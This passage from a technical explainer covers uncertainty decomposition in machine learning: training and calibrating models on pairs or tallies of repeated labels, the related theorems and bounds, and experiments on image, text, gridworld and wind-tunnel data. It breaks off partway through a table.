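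These results do not show that *JUCAL*'s joint predictions are accurate, because *JUCAL* chooses its constants by the log loss of single labels. For the original four members, setting c₂ to 2 changes their probabilities from 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.99, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.01. The average stays at 0.5, so the log loss of any single label for this drawing does not change. But the conditional prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and the epistemic part of the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.64 bits. *JUCAL* would have to choose between these versions using other drawings, assuming that the same constants suit all of them. Two labels for the same drawing would give direct evidence, because they would match 70% of the time if the original members were right and 86% if the rescaled ones were.

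## Training a model on two labels per input

An ensemble trained on single labels gives a good joint prediction only if its members happen to disagree by the right amount. Two labels per input give direct evidence of what that amount is. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. The model outputs 50% for a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, with each doctor equally likely to say yes or no, or half of the scans may clearly call for a cast while the other half clearly don't.

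If each scan has one label and no scan appears twice, half of the labels in the group will be "cast" in either case, and more scans of the same kind will only confirm the 50%. If two doctors label each scan independently, the cases are easy to tell apart.

| | "Cast" among single labels | Both say "cast" | They disagree | Neither says "cast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every scan is ambiguous** | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
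| **Half clearly yes, half clearly no** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These numbers match those in the two duck-rabbit tables, but here they are frequencies that anyone can count in the data. The example depends on the model being unable to tell the scans apart. A better model might learn to separate the clear cases using single labels alone, and its predictions would then move towards 0 and 1. But if a prediction stays at 50%, single labels cannot show whether the scans are ambiguous or the model is not good enough.

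### What single labels cannot establish

The statistician Rina Foygel Barber proved a general version of this limit in 2020. Suppose a method produces an interval for each input's label rate and guarantees, without any assumptions about the data, that 95% of the intervals contain the true rate. If the method has only one label per input, its intervals must also contain a new label for the input, written as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time, because the data would look the same if every label rate were 0 or 1, and the guarantee must hold in that case too. When the true rate is 0.5 for every input, both labels are equally common, so at least 90% of the intervals must run from 0 to 1.

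Methods that use one label per input avoid this limit by making assumptions, for example about how quickly the label rate can change between similar inputs. When the assumptions fail, these methods can be confidently wrong, as the ensemble and the Gaussian process were.

A recent test of epistemic uncertainty, from Hoarau's *Can we trust our models?* (2026), has the same limitation. It applies to models that report a distribution over possible label rates. The test takes all inputs for which a model reports the same distribution and compares the mean of that distribution with the share of positive labels. This can reveal, for example, that an ensemble's average prediction is too high wherever its members disagree. Hoarau proves that if a model passes, the spread of its distribution provides no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

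Passing the test therefore does not show that the spread is the right size. A model that predicts a label rate of either 0 or 1 for the X-rays, with equal probability, passes whether the scans are clear or ambiguous, because its mean prediction is 0.5 and half of the labels are positive. A model that predicts a label rate of exactly 0.5 also passes in both cases. Two labels per scan would show which model is right.

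### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues proposed training on pairs in 2024. The method has three steps:

1. Collect two independent labels for each training input, for example by asking two randomly chosen people.
2. Train the model to predict the pair, using the ordinary log loss on the probability it gave to the two labels together.
3. For a new input, compare the model's prediction for the second label with and without sight of the first.

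The third step needs no real labels, because the model's own answer can serve as the first one.

Training works because the log loss of a pair has two parts:

log loss = −ln P(first label) − ln P(second label, given the first)

The second part is lower if the model uses the first label whenever it is informative. For the clear X-rays, a model that ignores the first label has an average loss of 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39 nats, while a model that always predicts a matching second label has an average loss of 0.69 nats. For the ambiguous X-rays, 1.39 nats is the lowest possible average, and a model that was certain of a match would have an infinite loss the first time two doctors disagreed. Johnson and colleagues call the model's use of the first label "cheating" and compare it to looking at a neighbour's paper, which helps a student only if they don't already know the answer.

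The model's output has to be large enough to describe a pair. With two possible labels, two numbers are enough: the marginal prediction m and the correlation ρ between the labels. Every calibrated joint prediction for two labels is then a mixture of the two extreme cases:

joint prediction = ρ × (table in which everyone agrees) + (1 − ρ) × (table of multiplied marginals)

For m = 0.7 and ρ = 0.286, the probability that both labels are "rabbit" is 0.286 × 0.7 + 0.714 × 0.49 = 0.55, as in the earlier worked example. Keeping ρ between 0 and 1 rules out negative variances.

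With ten possible labels, the network outputs a table of 100 probabilities, one for each pair of labels. Johnson and colleagues make the table symmetric by adding the table of scores to its transpose before converting the scores to probabilities. A symmetric table can still imply a negative variance, so they also add a penalty to the loss when it does. For text, the model writes one response after the other. Padding the first response to a fixed length helps because the second then always starts at the same position.

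### Why calibration on pairs is enough

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies among inputs that it treats alike. It is second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates how much the true label rates vary among those inputs. The central theorem of Johnson and colleagues is that a model calibrated on pairs of labels for the same input is automatically second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs. A model can therefore be trained for second-order calibration even though nobody observes the true label rates.

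The proof applies the earlier derivation of Var(θ) to the group of all drawings that get the same prediction from a model. A model calibrated on pairs predicts the true share of "rabbit, rabbit" pairs in this group, so its pair covariance equals the variance of the true label rates within the group. With more than two labels, the pair covariance of two different labels likewise equals the covariance of their true rates. The derivation also works in reverse, since the averages and covariances determine the probability of every pair.

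The theorem makes no assumption about how label rates depend on the inputs, and it applies even to models that fit the data poorly. In the one-dimensional problem on which the ensemble failed, the network trained on pairs could not learn the rapid changes near 0 either, but its reported variance there matched the actual squared distance between its predictions and the true rates. The variance measures differences between inputs that the model has failed to distinguish, whatever the reason.

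The theorem requires the model to be calibrated on pairs of labels, which training encourages but cannot guarantee. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct, so a miscalibrated model can always lower its loss by becoming better calibrated. A real network may still be miscalibrated because it is too small, has too little training data or overfits.

### Variance and confidence

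Let p(y) be the marginal probability of label y, and p(y|y) the probability that the second label is y when the first was also y. The variance derived earlier is then:

variance = p(y) × (p(y|y) − p(y))

Johnson and colleagues also define a confidence, which compares the same two probabilities as a ratio:

confidence = p(y) ÷ p(y|y)

The ratio is easier to use when each possible answer has a tiny probability.

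| Label and joint prediction | First prediction | After seeing the same label | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit", people evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Rabbit", answer not yet learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Rabbit", earlier worked example | 0.7 | 0.786 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| "Duck", earlier worked example | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

For the evenly split drawing, a confidence of 1 means that the model has the label rate right, not that the next person will say "rabbit". The model still cannot predict the next answer better than a coin toss. In the worked example, both labels have the same variance, but confidence is lower for "duck" because an error of the same size matters more for a less common label.

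### How far the prediction can be from the truth

For a model calibrated on pairs, the variance equals the average squared difference between its prediction and the true label rate. This follows directly from the theorem, because the prediction is the average rate in the group. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then gives an error interval. For any β between 0 and 1:

At most a share β of inputs have a true rate that differs from the prediction by √(variance/β) or more.

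For the interval to hold for 95% of inputs, β must be 0.05, and the interval then extends about 4.5 standard deviations to each side. With a variance of 0.0025, as under the Beta(50, 50) belief, that is 0.22 to each side, although about 95% of that distribution lies within 0.1 of its mean. The interval is wide because it has to hold for every distribution with the same variance. Narrowing it to 0.1 on each side would require a variance of 0.0005. At that variance, one label moves a prediction of 0.5 by only a tenth of a percentage point.

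The confidence gives a more useful bound when there are many possible answers. Johnson and colleagues call an answer a statistical hallucination if its true probability is zero, that is, if the people or experts whom the model imitates would never give it. The fraction of answers that are statistical hallucinations is at most 1 − confidence.

To see why, suppose that a share h of the inputs in a group have a true rate of 0 for some answer. The average rate is p(y), so the remaining inputs must have an average rate of p(y)/(1 − h). The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the probability of seeing the answer twice is at least:

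(1 − h) × (p(y)/(1 − h))² = p(y)²/(1 − h)

The model's probability of seeing the answer twice is p(y) × p(y|y). Rearranging gives 1 − h ≥ p(y)/p(y|y), where the right-hand side is the confidence. For the unlearned rabbit, at most half of such drawings can be ones that nobody calls a rabbit, and exactly half are. The bound is exact when the answer has the same probability on every input for which it is possible. If that probability also varies for other reasons, such as writing style, the confidence falls and the bound overstates the risk.

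A system can use this to decide when to answer. It generates a response, calculates the confidence and withholds the response if the confidence is below 0.95. If the model is calibrated on pairs, at most 5% of the responses the system gives will be impossible. The guarantee requires that the system choose responses using only the model's pair predictions, so it would not cover a user who picked out the questions that the model gets wrong.

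### Using held-out pairs to correct a model

With label pairs held out of training, we can measure the size of a model's errors even if the model is badly calibrated. We write "rabbit" as 1 and "duck" as 0, subtract the model's prediction from each label, and multiply the two differences. Because the labels are independent, the product averages to the squared error, (θ − prediction)².

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and the true rate is 0.9. Two people's labels agree 82% of the time, and multiplying their differences from the prediction then gives 0.25. They disagree 18% of the time, which gives −0.25. The average is 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16, the square of the 0.4 gap between the prediction and the true rate. With only one label, the squared difference is 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1, so the average would be the same if the true rate were 0.5.

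Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the model's reported variance and average the results over many inputs. If the average is 1, the variances are about right overall. If it is 4, the squared errors are four times as large as reported and the error intervals should be twice as wide. They use an upper limit for this average to allow for sampling error. The resulting intervals are valid without assumptions about the label rates, a guarantee that Barber's theorem rules out when each input has only one label. Their proof covers two possible labels, and the stated coverage applies to all inputs together, so actual coverage may be lower for some kinds of input and higher for others.

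The correction needs a lot of data if the reported variances are small. Johnson and colleagues set a minimum variance to keep the division stable. With a minimum standard deviation of 0.02 and a million pairs, the simplest upper limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds about 6 to an average that should be near 1. Raising the minimum to 0.05 reduces the added amount to about 1. Johnson and colleagues got much tighter limits with a newer method based on betting strategies.

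Ahdritz and colleagues use held-out pairs of labels to add a joint prediction to an ordinary classifier without retraining it. They group inputs by the classifier's prediction, collect two labels for each input in a sample from each group, and use the observed share of each label pair as the group's joint prediction. For example, if 1,000 drawings in a group produce 550 pairs of "rabbit" labels, 150 pairs of "duck" labels and 300 pairs that disagree, the joint prediction is 55% both "rabbit", 15% both "duck" and 30% disagreement, the same as in the earlier worked example.

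For two possible labels, their general bound requires about 1,000 pairs per group to estimate the distribution of pairs to within 0.1 with 95% probability. This error is a distance between distributions, and an estimate of the share of "rabbit" pairs alone would usually be much more accurate. The method is simple, but it assigns the same variance to every drawing in a group. A model trained on pairs can instead learn that some drawings with a prediction of 0.7 are more ambiguous than others.

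### Photographs that people label differently

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. With so many labels, they could estimate the true label rates closely enough to check a model's reported variance. They trained each network first on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each and then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested it on the other half. At each step, the pair models received two randomly chosen labels for an image as a pair, while the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples.

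The researchers also built a harder version of the task. They split each of the ten classes into three and assigned the new labels at random in fixed proportions, which added aleatoric uncertainty. They also applied the same rearrangement to the central pixels of every image. This made the images harder for the networks to learn but left the true label rates unchanged, because the rearrangement is reversible.

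The table compares each method's average predicted variance with its actual squared error, summed over the labels and averaged over eight training runs. SNGP is a kind of network designed to respond to how far an input is from the training data.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair model, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
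| Pair model, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| All uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble was about as accurate as the best pair model, but the disagreement among its members suggested an error only about a quarter of the true size. On the harder task, its error nearly tripled while its predicted variance stayed at 0.014, so someone relying on that variance would not have noticed the decline.

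The averages could match because errors cancelled out, so the researchers also sorted the predictions into 100 groups by reported variance and compared the two numbers within each group. The average discrepancy was 0.009 for the best pair model, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.056 for the epinet. On the harder task, the discrepancies were 0.011, 0.134 and 0.089.

Training on pairs reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. SNGP classified 94.9% of the images correctly whether it was trained on pairs or single labels, while the ordinary network classified 93.6% correctly with pairs and 93.9% with single labels.

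The advantage of training on pairs over very simple methods depends on the task. When the researchers only rearranged the pixels, most of the uncertainty was epistemic, and counting all of it as epistemic gave a discrepancy of 0.051, slightly better than the ordinary pair model's 0.056. SNGP trained on pairs did best, with 0.029, but these figures come from a single training run.

The test images also came from the same source as the training images. In the one-dimensional problem, the pair network was overconfident for inputs outside the range of its training data. Training on pairs makes it possible to identify what a model has not learned about familiar kinds of input, so a system that will encounter unfamiliar kinds needs another method as well.

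### Statements about the digits of π

A second experiment tested the confidence measure on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model (19 million parameters) to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, which might name it, spell it, count the letters in its name or say whether it was even. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. For each of the first 3,000 digits, they sampled 120 answers from the model and checked whether they were true.

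The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight. It gave the answer "That's eight" a probability of only about 0.06, because the same thing can be said in many other ways. Showing the model that answer first barely changed the probability, so the confidence was about 1. The model had not learned digit 2506. Its confidence was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.28 for a statement that the digit is spelled with five letters. These are close to the 0.5 and 0.3 expected from guessing, since five of the ten digits are even and three have five letters. For "Sure, that's six", the confidence was 0.25, higher than the 0.1 expected from guessing.

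Across all samples with a confidence below 1, the share of false statements was usually slightly lower than 1 minus the confidence, as the bound predicts. The task is favourable because each statement has the same probability for every digit it is true of.

Some confidences were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model because it implies a negative variance. Values between 1 and 2 usually belonged to correct answers. For example, a correct answer that spelled out "eight" had a confidence of 1.2. But the model also produced the false statement that "eight" is spelled with eight letters, with a confidence of about 15,000. It gave this statement a very low probability as a first answer and a far lower one as a second answer. In such cases, the model's second prediction tended to be more accurate than its first.

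A filter that kept the answers with the highest confidence would therefore keep some of the worst ones. Johnson and colleagues instead rank answers by how far their confidence is from 1 in either direction. They compared this with ranking answers by probability, by average probability per word or symbol, and by how many other samples had the same meaning. For the same share of questions answered, their method produced about as many false statements as the alternatives, or fewer.

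### Imitating experts who can see more

In the third experiment, a model learned to cross a grid by imitating expert routes. A frozen lake of nine squares lies between the start and the goal, and one of its squares is unsafe. The experts always know which one and avoid it, but the model's input includes its location only half the time. Crossing the centre of the lake earns 20 points and going around it earns 19, so experts often cross when the route is safe.

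A model that only imitates these routes will also cross when it cannot see the unsafe square, and will sometimes step on it. Johnson and colleagues therefore trained a model with 85 million parameters on pairs of expert routes that shared the same unsafe square. If the first route crosses the lake at some point, that point must be safe, so the model gives the same route a higher probability as the second answer, and its confidence in that route is low.

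A straight route across the lake uses three of the nine squares. If each square is equally likely to be the unsafe one, the route is unsafe in a third of cases. Experts never take it in those cases, so the bound limits its confidence to at most 0.67. The researchers rejected routes whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. When the unsafe square was hidden, only routes around the lake remained. When it was visible, the model crossed the lake much as the experts did, although the strict threshold occasionally rejected a safe route.

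The result depends on how the pairs were collected. If the two experts had faced different unsafe squares, seeing one route would not have helped the model predict the other. Every route would have had a confidence of 1, so the filter would have allowed the model to cross. Johnson and colleagues generalize that the true input is whatever information makes the two answers independent, even if the model receives only part of it. Uncertainty about anything the two answers share but the model can't see counts as epistemic, and uncertainty about anything that varies between them counts as aleatoric.

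### When the two labels are not independent

The same rule explains how carelessly collected pairs mislead a model. Suppose the second labeller can see the first answer and copies it with probability c, but otherwise answers independently. The pair covariance is then:

c × m(1 − m) + (1 − c) × Var(θ)

If people are evenly split over a drawing and 20% of second answers are copies of the first, the covariance between the two labels is 0.05, although the variance of the label rate is 0. After a first "rabbit", the model learns to predict a second with probability 0.6. This gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.22 for a rate that is exactly 0.5, so more labels would wrongly appear to be worth collecting.

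Asking one person twice has a similar effect. Suppose half of all people always see the duck and half always see the rabbit. Two answers from the same person will always match, so the pairs look as if everyone agreed about the drawing. A model trained on these pairs correctly predicts what that person will say next, but its variance reflects differences between people as well as between drawings. Learning about the label rate in the population requires asking two different people, chosen independently.

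Someone with an ordinary dataset might try to use the method by entering each label twice, which is the extreme case of copying. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained this way recovers only the total uncertainty. With c = 1, the formula above gives m(1 − m), whether the drawing is ambiguous or the model hasn't learned it.

Foglia and colleagues extended the method to numerical outputs. They also demonstrated the problem on simulated measurements whose noise varied with x. A model trained on 1,000 inputs with two independent measurements each had large covariance only outside the range of the training data. When the model was trained on copied measurements, its covariance peaked at x = 0, where the noise was greatest.

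Before training, one can test for dependence between labels by collecting a few hundred pairs for a single drawing, using the procedure planned for the whole dataset. Every pair then has the same label rate, so independent answers should have no covariance. If half of the answers are "rabbit", half of the pairs should match. A match rate of 60% would suggest that labellers are copying, or that something else they share is affecting both answers. The test needs a drawing that people disagree about, because everyone gives the same answer for a clear one.

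### When an outcome happens only once

Some outcomes cannot be observed twice. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome and note that this limit is inherent in the problem. A second doctor's opinion is easy to collect, but a model trained on doctors' opinions would measure its uncertainty about what doctors say rather than about the patient's outcome. For example, two doctors can agree about an X-ray and both be wrong about whether the bone will heal without a cast.

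When the aim is to train a small model to imitate a large one, the large model can also supply as many answers as needed. The pairs of answers then measure how closely the small model matches the large one, but they don't reveal any errors in the large model.

With measurements over time, it may be possible to split one recording in two. Foglia and colleagues did this with recordings of drone noise, treating the two halves as separate runs of the same experiment. This assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout the recording. A misplaced microphone would affect both halves, so the model would classify the resulting variation between recordings as epistemic.

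Pairs can also come from exact repeats of an input. If a model receives only a patient's age group, sex and type of fracture, many patients will have identical inputs, and two of them chosen at random provide two independent outcomes for that input. Uncertainty due to other differences between the patients then counts as aleatoric, even if a more detailed record would help predict the outcome. Pairing patients whose records are similar but not identical requires assuming that their outcome rates are nearly the same.

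## More than two labels per input, and numerical outputs

The joint prediction for two labels determines only the mean and variance of the label rate, and very different distributions can share both. Let θ be the label rate for "rabbit". Suppose one network assigns equal probability to θ being 0.3 or 0.7. Another assigns 8% probability to θ being 0, 84% to 0.5 and 8% to 1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so they give identical tables for two labels.

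| Probability that everyone asked says "rabbit" | θ is 0.3 or 0.7 | θ is 0, 0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 people | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 people | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 4 people | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| 10 people | 0.014 | 0.081 |

Three labels don't distinguish the two beliefs either, but only because both are symmetric around 0.5. The difference appears with the fourth label and then grows. After ten "rabbits" in a row, the first network predicts another with probability 0.70 and the second with probability 0.995. The difference matters to someone looking for drawings that everybody reads the same way, because about one in six drawings qualify if the second belief is right and none do if the first is.

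### What each further label adds

The average of θ^m is called the m-th moment of the distribution of θ, and it equals the probability that m people all say "rabbit". Joint predictions for k labels therefore contain the first k moments and nothing else, because the probability of any other combination follows from those moments. For example, the probability of "rabbit, rabbit, duck" is the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is the second moment minus the third.

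To estimate the m-th moment from data, we compute the share of possible selections of m labels from an input's k labels that are all "rabbit". If three of four people said "rabbit", three of the six possible pairs are "rabbit, rabbit", so the estimate of θ² is 0.5. Averaging such estimates over many inputs gives the right second moment. Squaring the observed share instead gives 0.75² = 0.56. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because chance makes the observed shares more spread out than the true rates.

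With few labels, the error is large. If people are evenly split over every drawing, two labels per drawing will produce "rabbit" shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 in a ratio of 1:2:1. These shares have a variance of 0.125, even though the true rate is the same for every drawing. This false variance falls to 0.025 with ten labels and 0.005 with fifty. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, warn that treating the shares from a few labels as the true rates biases estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, though for simplicity they treat them that way in their own experiments.

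Higher moments can also narrow the error interval around a prediction. With the variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality puts at least 95% of label rates within √(0.04/0.05) = 0.89 of the mean, which excludes no possible rate. Ahdritz and colleagues use the same argument with a higher moment. If θ is 0.3 or 0.7, the average fourth power of its distance from the mean is 0.0016, and the interval shrinks to (0.0016/0.05)^(1/4) = 0.42 on each side. If θ is 0, 0.5 or 1, the interval still covers every possible rate, because 16% of the drawings have a θ of 0 or 1 and the interval can leave out at most 5%.

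### Predicting a distribution over label distributions

The limit of this process is a model that predicts the whole distribution of θ. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model that outputs a distribution over label distributions a higher-order predictor. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs it treats alike, the true label distributions vary exactly as it predicts. Nobody can check this directly because the true label distributions are unobserved.

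One can check k-th order calibration. It requires that, among inputs the model treats alike, the predicted probability of each possible tally of k labels match its observed frequency. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is calibration on pairs, the condition in Johnson and colleagues' theorem.

As k grows, k-th order calibration approaches the full version. If a model's predicted tallies are wrong by at most ε, its predicted distribution over label distributions is wrong by at most:

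ε + (number of classes)/(2√k)

The error here is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. The second term arises because a tally of k labels gives the true rates with sampling noise, and the standard deviation of each class's share is at most 1/(2√k). With two classes and perfectly predicted tallies, the average error in θ itself is at most 0.25 for four labels, and this bound falls only to 0.05 for a hundred.

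Two methods achieve k-th order calibration, and both extend methods for pairs. One trains a network to predict the tally, using log loss with each possible tally as a class. The other corrects a trained classifier group by group, using k labels per held-out input instead of two.

Both methods become more demanding as the number of possible tallies grows. There are (number of classes)^k ordered lists of k labels. Ignoring the order reduces this number, but it still grows quickly if there are many classes. The last two columns give the number of inputs per group that Ahdritz and colleagues' bound requires to estimate the distribution of tallies to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

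| Labels per input | Tallies, two classes | Tallies, ten classes | Inputs per group, two classes | Inputs per group, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 55 | 1,015 | 8,224 |
| 4 | 5 | 715 | 1,292 | 99,720 |
| 10 | 11 | 92,378 | 2,124 | 12.8 million |

With two classes, going from two labels per input to ten only doubles the number of inputs required. With ten classes, the guarantee soon requires an impractical amount of data as that number grows, although a single quantity, such as average entropy, can be estimated well with much less.

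### Why the choice of entropy matters

Whether two labels per input are enough depends on how one measures uncertainty. Brier entropy, scaled to equal 1 for an even split, is 4θ(1 − θ). Its average over a group of inputs is four times the difference between the first and second moments of θ, so two labels per input determine it. This average is also easy to observe, because it is twice the rate at which two people disagree. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 pairs of labels are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

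Shannon entropy, the usual kind, is not a polynomial in θ. Written as a series around an even split, it contains every even power of 1 − 2θ, so each new even moment can change its average. The two beliefs from the start of this section show the effect:

| | θ is 0.3 or 0.7 | θ is 0, 0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part, Brier | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Epistemic part, Brier | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Aleatoric part, Shannon (bits) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
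| Epistemic part, Shannon (bits) | 0.12 | 0.16 |

No amount of data on pairs of labels could show that the Shannon entropies differ. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that enough labels per input give the average Shannon entropy to any desired accuracy, but the number of inputs their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of labels per input. They recommend Brier entropy for most practical purposes, since with two classes the two measures never differ by more than 0.15. This is sensible unless a decision depends on log loss itself.

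### Experiments with images

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the correction method on CIFAR-10H, the small photographs with at least 50 labels each. They trained an ordinary classifier on 45,000 other photographs with one label each. They sorted images into 100 groups by the predicted class and its probability, collected tallies on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested on the other half. The error in the table is the average gap between the estimated aleatoric uncertainty and the true average for the image's group, with uncertainty measured by Shannon entropy.

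| Method | Error in aleatoric uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| Single labels | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| 2 labels per image | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| 5 labels per image | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| 10 labels per image | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| 50 labels per image | 0.026 | 91.2% |

Two labels per image did no better than an ensemble, which needed no repeated labels, while ten reduced the error by more than two thirds. But the number of images stayed the same, so the model with 50 labels per image used 25 times as many labels as the one with two. The method also computed entropies directly from the tallies, so part of the error with two labels comes from the bias described above rather than a lack of information.

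The absolute errors are hard to interpret. According to the paper, the average entropy of the human labels is 0.17, so a method that assigned zero aleatoric uncertainty to every image should have an average error of about 0.17, lower than the ensemble's. The trend across rows is more informative than any single row.

A second experiment compared the two ways of using repeated labels on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces. Each photograph has labels from ten people, who each chose one of ten options, such as "happy" or "neutral".

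| Labels per image | Error, trained on tallies | Error, corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.139 |
| 10 | not tested | 0.041 |

Correcting a finished classifier worked better than direct training for every number of labels above one, and the gap widened as the directly trained network's output layer grew. Direct training raised accuracy slightly, from 80.2% to about 82%. The two methods grouped the images differently, so the comparison is inexact. The last row makes the correction look better than it is, because the "true" label rates on FER+ are tallies of ten labels and contain the same sampling noise as the tallies used for the correction.

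### When the output is a number

For a measurement such as a force or a temperature, tallies are of no use, because two measurements are almost never identical. Foglia and colleagues use the covariance of two repeated measurements instead. Their derivation starts from the law of total variance. For a group of inputs that a model cannot tell apart:

variance of a measurement = average noise variance + variance of the true means

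The first term is aleatoric, and the second is epistemic because it comes from treating different inputs as the same. A calibrated model trained on single measurements outputs only the sum of the two.

Now take two independent measurements, y₁ and y₂, of the same input. If the true mean for that input is μ, the average of y₁ × y₂ is μ², since independent noise cancels out. Over the whole group, the average product is therefore the average of μ². Subtracting the square of the average measurement leaves the variance of μ:

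covariance of y₁ and y₂ = variance of the true means

If one writes "rabbit" as 1 and "duck" as 0, μ becomes θ and this is the earlier formula for the pair covariance.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common conditions. The mean lift on a wing is 10 newtons in one and 14 in the other, and the noise has a variance of 9 in both. The overall mean is 12 and the total variance is 9 + 4 = 13. The average product of two measurements from the same condition is (100 + 196)/2 = 148, so their covariance is 148 − 12² = 4. If the mean were 12 in both conditions and the noise variance were 13, a single measurement would have the same mean and variance as before, but the covariance between two measurements would be 0.

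To obtain the covariance from a trained network, Foglia and colleagues give the network an extra input for an earlier answer. During training, this input holds a constant when the network predicts the first measurement, and the real first measurement when it predicts the second. The calculation for a new input then has four steps:

1. Run the network without an earlier answer to get a mean and a variance.
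2. Draw many possible answers from the predicted distribution.
3. Feed each answer back with the same input and note the new mean.
4. Multiply each answer by the new mean that it led to, average the products, and subtract the square of the original mean.

In the wing example, the best straight-line prediction of the second answer moves by 4/13 of the first answer's distance from the mean, so a first answer of 15 newtons raises the prediction from 12 newtons to about 12.9.

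The last step subtracts one large number from another, which makes the result sensitive to sampling error. With 100 sampled answers, the standard error in the wing example would be about 5.7, which is larger than the covariance. Subtracting the original mean from both the answer and the new mean before multiplying them gives the same result on average, but reduces the standard error to about 0.6.

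The covariance measures only uncertainty about the mean. If the two conditions had the same mean lift but different amounts of noise, the covariance would be 0, even though the model could not tell which condition it was in. Foglia and colleagues take the absolute value of the covariance, which hides negative values that would be a warning sign.

Single measurements are enough when the output has no noise, because a second measurement would equal the first, so a copied value is as good as a real repetition. Foglia and colleagues use this to explain ZigZag, an earlier method that Durasov and colleagues published in 2024. ZigZag feeds a network's answer back into the network and measures uncertainty by how much the answer changes. For noiseless outputs, this change equals the covariance divided by the prediction, ignoring signs.

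### Tests on wings and propellers

In simulated data, Foglia and colleagues raised the noise to three times its lowest level, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. They then used wind-tunnel measurements of the lift and drag on a wing section. The training data covered angles from −11° to 11° at four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second. For each combination of angle and speed, they picked 250 random moments from a ten-second recording as first measurements and another 250 as second measurements. They tested at 4.7 metres per second, slower than any speed in training.

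For the propeller recordings, the network predicted the strength of five peaks in the sound from the number of blades, the rotation speed and the position of the microphone. There were 780 combinations, and the researchers left out all those with either two or three blades. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

| Test condition | R², training | R², test | Average covariance, training | Average covariance, test |
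|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, slower air | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.0009 | 0.0117 |
| Propeller, two blades | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| Propeller, three blades | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.026 | 0.040 |

The covariance rose whenever the predictions got worse. It rose less for three-bladed propellers, where the network could interpolate between two and four blades, than for two-bladed ones, where it had to extrapolate. The wing result is less precise than it looks, because the test covariance varied across five training runs by almost as much as its average.

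These tests show that the covariance moves in the right direction, but not that it has the right size. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, and nothing guarantees that the model is calibrated at an air speed that was not in its training data. One could check the size with repeated measurements at the test conditions, just as with held-out pairs of labels.

### How many labels to buy

It is worth checking whether repeated labels would change a decision before paying for them. Peale and colleagues used higher-order calibration to decide whether a cheap model should answer, consult an expert or abstain. An expert can remove only the epistemic part of the expected loss, so the system consults one when that part exceeds the expert's fee, unless abstaining has a lower total cost. On synthetic data, this rule clearly outperformed consulting the expert about the inputs with the highest total uncertainty.

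On CIFAR-10H and two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and ChaosNLI, separating the two parts of the uncertainty made little difference once the cheap model was calibrated. The groups of inputs with high total uncertainty also had high aleatoric uncertainty, so the ranking hardly changed. Peale and colleagues suspect that the training or the grouping caused this, not the data, since people disagree more about some of the images and sentences than others. A pilot with five labels each for several hundred inputs would show whether a new dataset has the same problem.

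If repeated labels are worthwhile, the next choice is between more inputs and more labels per input. Ahdritz and colleagues leave this question open, but one can calculate the answer for a single group of inputs. The table gives the standard error of the estimated variance of θ when a group receives 10,000 labels in total, assuming that further inputs cost nothing.

| True label rates in the group | 2 labels per input | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
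|---|---|---|---|---|
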